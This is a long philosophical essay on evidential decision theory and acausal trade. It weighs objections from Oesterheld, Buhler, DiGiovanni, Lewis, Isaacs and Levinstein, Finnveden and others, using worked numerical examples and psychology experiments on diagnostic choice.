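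Oesterheld draws from such cases the general principle that if an agent does something only because of a reason X, its act is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about X. In an acausal deal, X is the evidential argument itself, so the agent's compliance is no evidence about partners who have never encountered the argument or who would comply anyway out of kindness or habit. Oesterheld's extreme case is a donation game against 19 people who make fun of superrationality whenever they can, where cooperating for superrational reasons would be fruitless.

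In most cases, an agent's knowledge of its reason for acting removes only part of the evidence that its act gives about a partner's choice. The remaining evidence is the gap between how likely the partner is to cooperate if the agent cooperates and how likely if the agent doesn't. This gap is proportional to the chance that the partner takes the evidential argument seriously, provided that the agent's act is no evidence about whether the partner takes it seriously.

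Suppose one player in ten in the donation game takes the argument seriously, and those who do are certain to make the same choice as the agent. Choosing C then raises the expected number of other cooperators by 1.9, less than the 2.5 needed to make C the better choice. With 200 players on the same terms, choosing C raises the expected number by almost 20, so the agent should choose C.

### Direct knowledge of the partner

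An agent can also learn about its partner from other sources, in which case its own choice gives it less new evidence. In Oesterheld's "devious postal worker" case, a player is about to post a C, for "cooperate", when a postal worker whose forecasts are near-perfect tells her that 18 of her 19 fellow players will defect.

If she trusts him, she expects one other cooperator whatever she sends, so C is worth $2 and D $7. Better news about the others wouldn't change her decision, because if he had told her that all 19 would cooperate, C would be worth $38 and D $43. Oesterheld uses the phrase "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapted from the writer Paul Almond, to describe her situation before she heard the forecast.

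Only a very good forecast has this effect. Suppose the partner in the running deal matches the agent's act with probability 0.9, whichever act that is, so the gap is 0.8. Someone then forecasts the partner's choice, and the forecast is equally accurate whatever the partner does.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Gap that remains |
|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.32 |
| 98.8% | 0.10 |
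| 99% | 0.08 |

EDT recommends complying until the forecast is about 98.8% accurate. An agent with a merely good forecast still learns enough from its own choice.

Knowledge of how similar agents have behaved reduces the gap too. Suppose the agent sees itself and its partner as two members of one large population, and at first considers every rate of compliance in that population equally likely. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession then applies. After k of m members have complied, the probability that the next one complies is (k + 1)/(m + 2). The agent's own act counts as one more observation, so if it has already watched n others,

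r = (k + 2)/(n + 3)

s = (k + 1)/(n + 3)

and the gap is 1/(n + 3). With no observations the gap is 1/3. With seven it is exactly 0.1, and an agent that has watched eight similar agents should refuse a deal with a single partner.

People usually have plenty of evidence of this kind about one another. Oesterheld thinks that superrationality therefore has few implications for dealings on Earth, so he applies it to distant agents, whose choices nobody has observed. Their remoteness keeps the agent's own choice informative about their choices, but it also makes it hard to know whether they resemble the agent.

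### Whether the link reaches agents with other values

*Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2022 post by Jim Buhler, gives three conditions for two agents' decisions to be linked. The agents need compatible decision theories, since a follower of CDT will refuse where a follower of EDT complies. They must form beliefs in similar ways, so that similar information leads them to similar conclusions about whether a link exists. They must also have seen compatible evidence. Two of Buhler's characters, John and Arif, both follow EDT but choose differently, because John believes that their decisions are linked and Arif doesn't.

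Buhler treats a link as all or nothing for simplicity. This approach can still represent partial links, because being unsure whether a full link exists is mathematically equivalent to believing in a partial one, according to the post's *Appendix*.

A commenter on the post objects that only the agents' beliefs matter, however they arrived at them. The commenter argues that if Alice and Bob reach the same beliefs by quite different routes, both apply EDT to them, and both believe that this is the case, they will cooperate. Buhler replies with a case in which Bob cooperates no matter what. Alice may believe that his choice is linked to hers, but he would still cooperate if she defected, and she would get a higher payoff.

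But that Bob doesn't use Alice's decision procedure, so he is not the Bob in the objection. Two agents who apply the same deterministic procedure to the same beliefs must make the same choice, even if their beliefs match by accident. Buhler's conditions make more sense as an account of when an agent has good reason to think its partner shares its beliefs. The commenter accepts that, in practice, matching beliefs usually come from similar ways of thinking and similar information.

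In a 2023 essay, Buhler argues that such grounds are rare because links are fragile. A person who hears the same fact on two different days may draw different conclusions, depending on her mood or on who tells her. Buhler says that on an ambitious day, he himself would list the conditions for a link, look for evidence that they hold, and work out from the payoffs whether to cooperate. On another day, he would presume there is no link, decide the matter isn't worth his time, and defect.

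This kind of variation weakens a link but may not destroy it. An agent working through the argument knows it is having an ambitious day. If its partner has such days half the time, and agents on ambitious days always reach the same verdict, the gap is still 0.5. Buhler would reply that two agents on ambitious days could also settle on different conditions for a link, just as he might have settled on different ones if he had talked to different people.

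Buhler's more serious objection is that links between decisions may come mostly from shared genes, experiences or design. These also shape values, so the links would then come with shared values. Suppose Alice plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after lunch, once against herself as she was before lunch and once against a randomly chosen superrational agent from somewhere in the multiverse. Buhler expects most people to bet that the earlier Alice is more likely to be linked with her. He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, and convergent evolution is a much rarer explanation.

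On this view, most of the agents linked with Alice want what she wants and have nothing to offer her. A few may want something else, but they became linked with her by a narrow and unusual route, so she can't assume that their values are typical of distant reasoners. To find out what they value, she would need to run simulations, which would probably use more resources than she would gain from the trade. Buhler accepts that in theory everyone should engage in ECL, but concludes that in practice Alice should act as if she had never heard of it.

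Buhler published the essay with a warning that he no longer agreed with all of it, and he thought a piece by Anthony DiGiovanni made the same case better. DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni takes this as a reason for humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences, not to let ECL guide their actions.

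Oesterheld considered whether people correlate only with their close copies. He doubted it because decision theories, as people now conceive of them, are compatible with a very wide range of minds. An agent can follow EDT whatever it values, and can assign its conditional probabilities in many different ways. So agents with different values can accept the same theory, but Buhler argues that accepting the same theory isn't enough. Buhler's lunch example makes it plausible that the earlier Alice is a closer match than any given stranger, but the link with a stranger could be weak without being zero, and there may be a great many strangers.

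### The reply from numbers

Suppose there are N partners, each with a gap of ε, and each brings the agent a benefit of b by complying. The agent's compliance then raises the expected number of partners who comply by Nε, so EDT recommends complying when

Nεb > the cost of complying

The running deal has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 10, so Nε must exceed 0.1. A gap of one in a million is enough if there are more than 100,000 partners.

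Oesterheld relies on this reasoning. He is willing to suppose that 99.99% of the agents in the multiverse decide whether to cooperate with no correlation to our decision, since the number of remaining agents may still be enormous. If our cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

Oesterheld thinks this is usually different from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that it outweighs the tiny probability that the promise is true. If a box holds a million balls, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls, although any particular ball is probably some other color. Similarly, if each of a billion partners has an independent 1% chance of being linked with the agent, about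 10 million of them almost certainly are.

However, the partners' chances of being linked with the agent may not be independent. If there is a 1% chance that all billion are linked and a 99% chance that none is, the expected number is still 10 million, but the agent will probably get nothing for its sacrifice. Much of the doubt about distant partners is of this kind. For example, if Buhler is right that links come mostly from a shared origin, he is right about nearly all of the strangers at once. If utility is proportional to the number who comply, EDT gives the same recommendation whether or not the chances are independent, but in the all-or-nothing case the agent is gambling on a small probability.

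The benefit from each partner must also stay the same as the number of partners grows. Suppose that each of a billion agents can give 10 units to one other agent, chosen at random. The chance that any one complier helps our agent is then about one in a billion, so b is 10 divided by a billion. With a gap of 1%, Nεb is only 0.1, which is less than the 1 unit our agent gives up by complying. The reply works when each act of compliance benefits many agents at once. In the donation game, a player who chooses C benefits everyone else. In ECL, someone who creates art benefits every agent that values the existence of art, wherever that agent lives.

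But if agents care about what happens everywhere, the cost can grow along with the benefit. Consider an agent that wants to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. When a distant agent with the same aim complies, it gives up a unit of suffering reduction for the sake of someone else's values. That is a loss by our agent's standards too. Suppose there are M of these like-minded agents, each with a gap of m, and N agents with other values who each bring 10 units to the agent's values by complying. The agent should then comply only when

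10Nε > 1 + Mm

Suppose M and N are both a million, and the gap is 0.5 for the like-minded agents and 0.01 for the others. Compliance is then evidence of a gain (Nεb) of 100,000 units and a loss of 500,001. The agent should refuse, even though the gain is 100,000 times what the agent itself gives up.

When both groups are large and equal in size, complying is better only if ε is more than a tenth of m. A larger universe doesn't strengthen the case for complying, because it has more agents of both kinds. The case is also no stronger if the others outnumber the like-minded because they hold many different values. Each of them then has more values to choose from when deciding whom to help, and will serve the agent's values less often.

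DiGiovanni's claim therefore weakens the case for acausal trade even in a vast universe, by an amount that depends on the difference in correlation and the gains from trade. If agents correlate twenty times as strongly with those who share their values, the deal in the running example fails. Oesterheld's suffering reducer could still trade in that case if others can do as much for her as she can for them, since she can produce 100 units for others by giving up 1 unit of her own.

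Buhler's doubts about whether we can know what strangers value also affect this calculation. If compliers serve the values they aim at only a fifth of the time, the expected benefit falls from 10 to 2, and ε has to be more than half of m. Nobody has a good estimate of either gap. The large-numbers reply makes the agent's own sacrifice negligible, but it doesn't show that the strangers' compliance is worth more than what like-minded agents give up by complying.

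### The evidential case for voting

Large elections are a more familiar case in which weak correlations with many people might add up. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes a US presidential election between Daisy and Donald, in which Daisy is a much better candidate. One of Daisy's supporters lives in a state that Daisy has a better than 99% chance of winning, so the supporter's vote will almost certainly not change the result. Even in a closely contested state, one estimate puts the chance of a single vote deciding the election at one in ten million. If the supporter considers only what her vote would cause, voting may not be worth missing a couple of hours of work.

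The paper argues that EDT makes a stronger case for voting. Members of the same demographic groups tend to vote alike, so a vote for Daisy in a safe state is evidence of votes for her in states she might lose. The paper also cites psychological research in which people estimated a group's views more accurately after being asked for their own. This suggests a person's own response is informative about others.

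One objection is that opinion polls provide so much evidence that a single vote adds none. The paper replies that polls usually leave the closest states uncertain, and that they can also reveal how similar other voters are. Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of the evidence a vote still adds. After a poll of 1,000 people, the probability that another voter chooses Daisy is 1/1,003 higher given one vote for her than given one vote against her. In a state with a million other voters, a vote for Daisy is then evidence of about 1,000 more, so it raises her chance of winning roughly a thousand times as much as its causal effect alone does.

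That calculation treats the voter as a random member of the population, which she isn't from her own point of view. She already knows, for example, that she is a college graduate who lives in a city, so her vote gives her no new information about which demographic groups she belongs to. If she votes because of the evidential argument, Oesterheld's principle also implies that she learns only about the few others who might be persuaded by it. The paper mentions the tickle defense only in a footnote, and its statistics about demographic groups make the evidence look stronger than it is.

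Even if the case for voting succeeds, it gives little support to acausal trade. The voters who most resemble a supporter of Daisy also want Daisy to win, so their votes are good news for that supporter. But when an agent considers an acausal deal, compliance by like-minded agents is bad news, because they give up something that the agent values.

### Negative correlation and the evidentialist's wager

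An agent's compliance could also be evidence that some distant agents refuse. Oesterheld doubts that this is common. If you thought that 0.1% of the agents who had considered ECL cooperated, and then learned that a randomly chosen one did, you would raise your estimate if you changed it at all. He also derives a limit on negative correlation. If compliance counts as 1 and refusal as 0 for each of n agents, the variance of the total equals the sum of the agents' own variances, which are at most 1/4 each, plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Since the variance of the total can't be negative, the average covariance is at least −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large. It can be as high as 1/4. Oesterheld sees this as a tentative reason to act as if positive correlations predominate. But the limit applies to the average over all pairs, and ECL depends on the pairs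 whose values differ. If the agents form two equal camps with different values, and each agent always matches its own camp and never matches the other, the covariances average exactly −1/(4(n − 1)). Every potential trading partner could therefore do the opposite of what the agent does, consistent with the limit. Oesterheld's point about learning from examples, rather than the limit, is the reason to think that this would be a strange coincidence among real agents.

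Someone who thinks EDT is probably false might still have a reason to act on it. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, describes an altruist who faces a Newcomb problem with doses of a life-saving cure. One box holds a single dose, and the other holds ten if a 99% reliable predictor expected her to take only that box. EDT favors taking that box alone by 8.8 lives, and CDT favors taking both by one life. If she gives EDT only 1% credence and weights each theory's stakes by her credence in it, she should take both. But if similar people elsewhere face the same choice, EDT's stakes rise while CDT's stay the same. About 1,025 such people are enough to reverse the recommendation, even if her choice raises the probability that each of them chooses as she does by only 1%. The paper leaves open whether a rational person should hedge between decision theories in this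 way. It also assumes that people who tend to choose as she does outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite, and says an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. But if she can't tell which group is larger, her choice is on average no evidence about what the others do. In an acausal deal, the wager gives more weight to whatever EDT recommends. EDT recommends refusing the deal if the agent's correlation with like-minded agents is strong enough compared with its correlation with everyone else.

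## The objection that evidential theory manages the news

A critic can accept that complying is strong evidence about what a distant partner does and still deny that this evidence is a reason to comply. The arguments from tickles, metatickles and deliberation were all meant to close the gap between r and s, but this objection would apply even if r were 1 and s were 0. In his 1981 paper *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis complained that EDT recommends acting to get "good news about matters which you have no control over". Isaacs and Levinstein quote his charge that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational". The proverbial ostrich buries its head to avoid seeing a danger, which spares it the bad news but leaves it no safer.

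The charge builds on Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They held that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. The answers are counterfactual conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". These can differ from indicative conditionals such as "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", which Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, thought persuaded one-boxers.

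An agent in the running deal can likewise believe that if it complies, its partner does too, while denying that its compliance would cause its partner's. Whatever the partner does, complying would leave the agent 1 unit worse off than refusing. Someone might object that if the agent were to comply, it would have to have been a different kind of reasoner, and then its partner would have been different too. Lewis called such conditionals "back-tracking" because they revise the past to fit the act, and he did not think they should guide a choice.

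### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists reply that people who follow the evidence end up better off. One-boxers usually leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. In the running deal, if many pairs of partners share a reasoning style in the way described earlier, those who comply average 7.2 units and those who refuse average 1.8. Ahmed and Price made this reply into an explicit argument in 2012. They argued that one-boxing has the higher average return and everyone can see that it does, so one-boxing foreseeably does better and CDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

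Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million to be had when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He took the moral from Gibbard and Harper, who said that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis said that the predictor "pre-rewards" the irrational choice, to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward.

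Schwarz makes the same point with smaller sums in *Poor one-boxers*. One-boxers mostly choose between $100 and $110, while two-boxers mostly choose between $0 and $10. The one-boxers have more money because they had better options, and they would have had even more if they had taken both boxes. In the running deal, most agents who comply chose between 9 and 10, and most who refuse chose between −1 and 0.

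The philosopher James Joyce also argues that a decision theory should evaluate acts from the standpoint of the person choosing. Barnett endorses this point in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, despite favoring one-boxing. The chooser believes that she can't affect the prediction, so to her, one-boxing is worth some fixed sum N and two-boxing is worth N + $1,000. If she knew in advance that she was going to meet the predictor, it would be rational for her to turn herself into a one-boxer, but Joyce thinks this is consistent with recommending both boxes once the prediction is fixed. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person creates in the long run rather than how much she ends up with.

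Lewis nevertheless thought the dispute ended in a standoff. Two-boxers would have a stronger case if they could describe a predictor who is just as unfair to evidentialists, but he showed that there can't be one. One candidate would be a predictor who convincingly announces that he will leave the million only for people who make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational.

- If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is strong evidence of the million, and EDT recommends it after all.
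- If it is taking both boxes, the same reasoning makes taking both boxes the choice that EDT recommends.
- If EDT ranks the two choices equally, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so EDT doesn't rank them equally.

Every possibility leads to a contradiction. Some of Lewis's colleagues suggested avoiding this by supposing that the subject is certain he will do the rational thing, infers that there is no million for him, and takes both boxes. Lewis objected that a person who is certain what he will do is no longer deliberating.

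An evidentialist can therefore still believe that rational people do better on average, except when they are surprised. But this is partly because of how EDT defines rational choice. It selects the act the agent associates with the best results, so people who perform that act will look successful whenever the agent's credences match the frequencies. Their success is not independent support for EDT, because it counts in the theory's favor only for those who already think an act should get credit for good fortune it did not cause.

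### Whether "mere news" begs the question

Evidentialists also object to the word "news". In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) recommends that people think about what their decisions reveal instead of what those decisions cause. If that is the right way to decide, the complaint that an act merely reveals a good outcome fails.

Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they explain why this reply is tempting. It seems natural to work out how much utility an act will bring you by considering only the worlds in which you perform it. In those worlds, the probability of any fact, even one the act can't affect, is its probability given the act. On this view, an agent complies because it wants the partner's 10 units, not because it wants to hear about them. It may never hear about them, since no message from the partner can arrive in an acausal deal.

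EDT also does not recommend every kind of wishful thinking, because it counts a good outcome in an act's favor only if the act is evidence of that outcome. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like if it told people to manipulate their beliefs directly, perhaps with a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. Suppose taking such a pill lowers an agent's payoff by 1 unit and would make the agent certain that its partner complies. Taking the pill is no evidence of compliance by the agent's present credences, so EDT advises against it.

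A defender of CDT can restate the complaint without the word "news" by saying that the agent gives up 1 unit and that doing so causes none of what it gets in the deal. An evidentialist will agree and ask why that matters, at which point neither side has given the other a reason to change its mind.

Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, notes that an act can carry the news that the world is good in ways the agent doesn't control, or the news that the act itself would make things better. Gallow thinks a rational agent should ignore only the first kind. This gives causalists a use for the evidence that acts provide, but it doesn't help acausal trade in the running deal. Complying makes the agent worse off by 1 whatever the partner does, so it can never carry the news that complying would do the agent good.

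### Why Newcomb's problem does not prove the charge

Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but chose a poor example. Philosophers still disagree about how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, and other theories recommend one-boxing without giving any weight to good news as such.

One of these is functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. It evaluates options by what would happen if the agent's decision procedure output them. An accurate predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, so a different output would mean a different forecast. The expected utility formula has the same form as CDT's, but holds fixed only what doesn't depend on the decision procedure. Another is Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, under which people should do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the beginning of their lives,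 before anyone had predicted anything. A causalist may think that these theories rely on the wrong conditionals or on bad metaphysics, but can't accuse them of managing the news, so one-boxing alone doesn't show that EDT manages the news.

A better example would be a case where EDT recommends something plainly foolish that its rivals, including those that favor one-boxing, do not recommend.

### John and the red light

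In Isaacs and Levinstein's example, kidnappers hold a man named John and secretly toss a fair coin. They will free him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, a light flashes once in each of two rounds. After heads, each flash is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. After tails, these probabilities are reversed.

Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red.

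Paying can't change how the coin landed. Yet John's credence that they will torture him is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. One way to get these figures is to count the red lights he can expect. If he never pays, he can expect 1.8 red lights after tails and 0.2 after heads, so a red light gives tails a probability of 1.8/2 = 0.9. If he always pays, a red light in the first round guarantees another in the second:

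Red lights after tails = 2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.89

Red lights after heads = 2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29

P(tails|red, pays) = 1.89/(1.89 + 0.29) ≈ 0.867

If John is someone who pays, the light he sees may be red only because he rigged it a moment ago, which makes it less alarming. The difference of about 0.033 is small, but torture is very bad. Since John pays $2 at most, under EDT he should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

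CDT and functional decision theory both recommend that John keep his money, because neither his act nor his decision procedure affects the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer whose biotech company warns her the day before each migraine. For an extra fee, the company will send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT doesn't recommend paying this fee, since she would have as many migraines as before. But if she has just received a warning, it would be good news to learn that she had paid the fee in the past. John is certain that he always makes the same choice, so he can get that kind of good news about his past by paying now.

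The example depends on a disputed question about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. According to the relevance-limiting thesis, learning something about one's position in time should never by itself change one's credences about what the world is like. On this view, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture is then 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84, whether he pays or not, so EDT no longer recommends paying.

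Most philosophers in the debate reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein also change the example so that the thesis makes no difference. A second coin toss determines whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John can never have the same experience twice. On every major view about such reasoning, the figures are now 0.9 and 0.867. For readers who think a person with memory loss can't be fully rational, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing John's other self with a twin, where both twins are sure that they choose alike.

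The tickle defense can't help EDT here, because how alarming John's light is depends on whether he actually pays, not on what he wants or believes beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they distrust such requirements because they sometimes rule out every available act.

The example also turns the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. The kidnappers torture half of the captives who are disposed to pay and half of those who aren't. Captives who pay see more red lights per instance of torture, but only because they pay to produce extra ones. They can expect 1.09 red lights, so they lose $1.09 on average. Using the same form as Ahmed and Price's argument, Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that EDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option, because everyone can see that not paying has the higher average return.

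### Whether the example carries over to acausal deals

The evidential case for complying relies on the general rule that a rational agent maximizes V. John's case is strong evidence against that rule, since it is hard to find anything he could want that he gets for his dollar. A defender of acausal trade who accepts this needs another reason to count the partner's choice in favor of complying.

The example gives no comparable reason to refuse the running deal, though. John's payment benefits only the kidnappers, while each act of compliance brings a partner 10 units. Copies are better off if they all comply than if they all refuse, whereas captives are just poorer if they all pay.

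The two cases also differ in how they select the people who have to choose. John faces his decision only when he sees red, and how often that happens depends on what he chooses. In the running deal, every agent faces the choice once, whether or not it will comply, so the averages of 7.2 and 1.8 cover all agents without counting any twice. If John could settle his policy before seeing any light, even EDT would recommend not paying, because his chance of torture would be 0.5 either way. Settling the policy in advance doesn't change what EDT recommends in the deal, provided the agent still doesn't know which reasoning style it has.

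Without EDT, the strength of the case for complying depends on why the partners are alike. Under functional decision theory, John should not pay, but an agent should comply in a deal with its copy, because both choices come from the same procedure. If the partners only share a reasoning style that inclines them toward compliance, and each decides separately, one procedure's output may not determine both choices. The agent's compliance may then be only good news about its own reasoning style, and the charge of managing the news is much harder to answer in that case.

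### Paying for good news in Fallenstein's exploit

The investment program in Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* also pays for good news. The program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher predicts the program's choice perfectly and, as before, demands money only if a scandal is coming or the program will pay, but not both.

Suppose the researcher asks for $1 million. Once the demand has arrived, paying means that there is no scandal, so V is −$1 million for paying and −$150 million for refusing. EDT therefore recommends paying this or any other demand below $150 million, even though the chance of a scandal was 0.4% all along.

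| | Programs that would pay | Programs that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a scandal | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Chance of receiving the demand | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss from scandals | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected payment to the researcher | $996,000 | $0 |

Among the programs that receive a demand, those that pay lose $1 million each and those that refuse lose $150 million each. An evidentialist who looked only at this group would conclude that paying leaves programs richer. Among all programs, those disposed to pay lose almost $1 million more on average than those disposed to refuse. As in John's case, the agent's disposition affects which situations it faces, and whether payers or refusers do better depends on which group one looks at.

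A program following EDT that learned of the plan in time would spend up to $996,000 to block the researcher's messages. That is better than paying the demand, but it is a strange precaution, since a program that could ignore the demand wouldn't need it.

Barnett discusses a version of this exploit in which a homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. A psychologist who never errs sends her a letter asking for $1,000, under the same kind of condition. Barnett thinks this case shows what is wrong with EDT more clearly than Newcomb's problem does. Newcomb's predictor uses his forecast to decide whether the million is there, whereas the psychologist learns about the termites but has no control over them.

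Barnett also considers a reply on behalf of EDT. The homeowner knows that the letter is truthful, so she can deduce that if she doesn't pay, she has termites. If one-boxers think that a past prediction can depend on a present choice in the relevant sense, they seem to have no reason to deny that past termites can too. Barnett answers that the things a person can influence, in the sense that matters, are those that depend on her being the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. The psychologist's prediction depends on that, but the termites don't. This answer gives a one-boxer a principled reason to refuse the demand, but it abandons EDT.

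Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the termite case supports Lewis's charge, but they prefer their own case because it needs no extraordinary predictor: John only has to predict himself. He also tampers directly with the signal that frightens him.

In both the exploit and an acausal deal, the agent gives something up because doing so is evidence of a benefit it doesn't cause. But the researcher provides no benefit. In the running deal, the partner gives something up to provide one, and the agent's compliance is evidence that the partner does so.

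An agent that relied on EDT for its deals could still be exploited in a similar way. Suppose someone who knows what the partner did demands a fee only if either the partner complied and the agent will pay, or the partner refused and the agent won't. Paying then proves that the partner complied, which is worth 10 units to the agent, so EDT recommends paying any fee below 10. A fee of 9.5 would be more than the 9 units that the agent gains when both comply. Nobody the agent could meet could observe a partner in another universe, so this threat mostly concerns partners in the agent's own universe.

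### When an evidential agent wants to know more

The charge that EDT commends the ostrich also suggests that its followers prefer not to know things. They do sometimes avoid information. For example, a Newcomb player who follows EDT turns down a peek into the opaque box. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a version in which avoiding the peek costs $1, and they consider it less damaging than John's case. The player spends $1 to keep herself from later making a choice that she now thinks is bad, whereas John's payment doesn't affect any later choice.

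An agent in the running deal has a similar reason to avoid a perfect forecast like the postal worker's, since it would refuse after hearing one. If r is 0.9 and s is 0.1, it would give up to 7 units, the difference between V(comply) and V(refuse), to remain ignorant.

Information about how closely the two agents are linked is different. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023), argues that partners with the same beliefs and opportunities will pay for such evidence if it is cheap enough and could change their decision. In his example, each side can pay $1 to give the other $3. Both have a button that reveals whether the gap is 0.5, which makes the deal worthwhile, or 0.1, which doesn't. Each does best to press the button and pay only if the gap is 0.5.

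In the running deal, suppose the gap is 0.5 if the partners reason alike and 0.05 if they don't. Complying is then better than refusing by 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 in the first case, and worse by 0.5 in the second. Suppose also that both agents can find out which case they are in, and that their resemblance extends to the choice of whether to seek this evidence. The table gives each policy's gain over refusing outright, before subtracting what the agents give up to get the evidence.

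| Credence that the partners reason alike | Comply regardless | Find out, and comply only if they do | Most the evidence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.55 | 3.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last row, an agent without the evidence would refuse, so the evidence makes the deal possible. Under CDT, none of this information would have value, because CDT recommends refusing in every case.

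Evidence about the link can leave the gap unchanged on average, while a perfect forecast of the partner's choice reduces it to zero, whichever choice it predicts. With a credence of 0.5 that the partners reason alike, the gap is 0.275 before the evidence arrives. The evidence then either raises it to 0.5 or lowers it to 0.05, and the average of the two is still 0.275. Finnveden proves that evidence leaves the gap unchanged on average if the probability of the evidence doesn't depend on the choices in question. He assumes that the agents can't predict or observe each other's choices, and he warns that his conclusions may fail without this assumption.

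His results are less intuitive when the influence is one-sided. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's. The gap is 0.5 in each case and zero in the other direction. If Alice sends money to Bob, this suggests that Bob will send money to Carol, which does Alice no good. If she sends it to Carol, this suggests that Bob will send money to her, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Under EDT, Alice should therefore benefit Carol, whose choice is evidence about her own, rather than Bob, whose choice her own is evidence about.

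The same is true of what Alice should investigate. Suppose each gap of 0.5 reflects an even chance that the link is perfect and an even chance that there is none, and that checking a link costs $0.10. If Alice checks her link to Bob and pays only if it exists, Bob will do likewise with his link to Carol. This halves both what Alice expects to pay and what she expects to receive, so her policy is worth only $0.15. If she instead checks Carol's link to her and pays only if it exists, Bob will likewise check Alice's link to him. He then always pays in the cases where her choice makes a difference, and her policy is worth $0.90. Finnveden finds it odd that Alice should care so little about whom she can influence.

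He also gives reasons why an agent might avoid information that has nothing to do with its partner's choice. Suppose two agents will never meet, and only one will turn out to be able to help the other, giving up 1 unit of value to provide 10. Before either knows which it will be, a shared policy of helping is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 to each, if they are certain to adopt the same policy. Once an agent learns that it is the one able to help, it has nothing to gain from helping. It would have been better off committing itself before it found out.

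Even an agent that can commit its future self will not always want it to cooperate. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each choose a successor to play a game with the payoffs of the running deal. Alice can choose a program that always defects or one that cooperates whenever cooperation looks best by her original credences. If Bob also chooses the cooperative program, the two programs will almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is an even chance that he does, so for her cooperative program, the expected gain from cooperating is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. But she believes that her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do. The defecting program therefore saves her 1 unit at no loss, and under EDT she should choose it. Finnveden expects that, in general, an evidential agent wants its successors to help those it was correlated with when it chose them, not those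 they later happen to be correlated with.

### Experiments on diagnostic choice

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that indicate good outcomes without causing them. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Some heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, while others heard that such people tolerate it less well. In the second test, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was associated with a long and healthy life.

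In the second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under one theory, a student could imagine that by voting she would induce like-minded people to vote. Under the other, her vote would indicate nothing about the result. A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but more students said they would vote after reading the theory that made their votes diagnostic.

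These results suggest that the appeal of good news is common. They don't show that the students were rational, and the cold-water result gives EDT little support. The tickle defense implies that a student who knew she was keeping her arm in the water to get a good sign would have no reason to regard it as one, so EDT would give her no reason to endure the cold. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, propose that people deceive themselves in this way when a situation is vague enough for them to see a deliberate act as something they merely observe about themselves. They tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

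The students in the voting experiment need not have deceived themselves. A person's decision to vote can be real evidence that similar people will vote, even if she knows exactly why she made it. Her situation is closer to that of an agent considering an acausal deal. But the experiment measured what students said they would do, and a causalist can regard their answers as a common mistake, the "voter's illusion" in the title of Quattrone and Tversky's paper.
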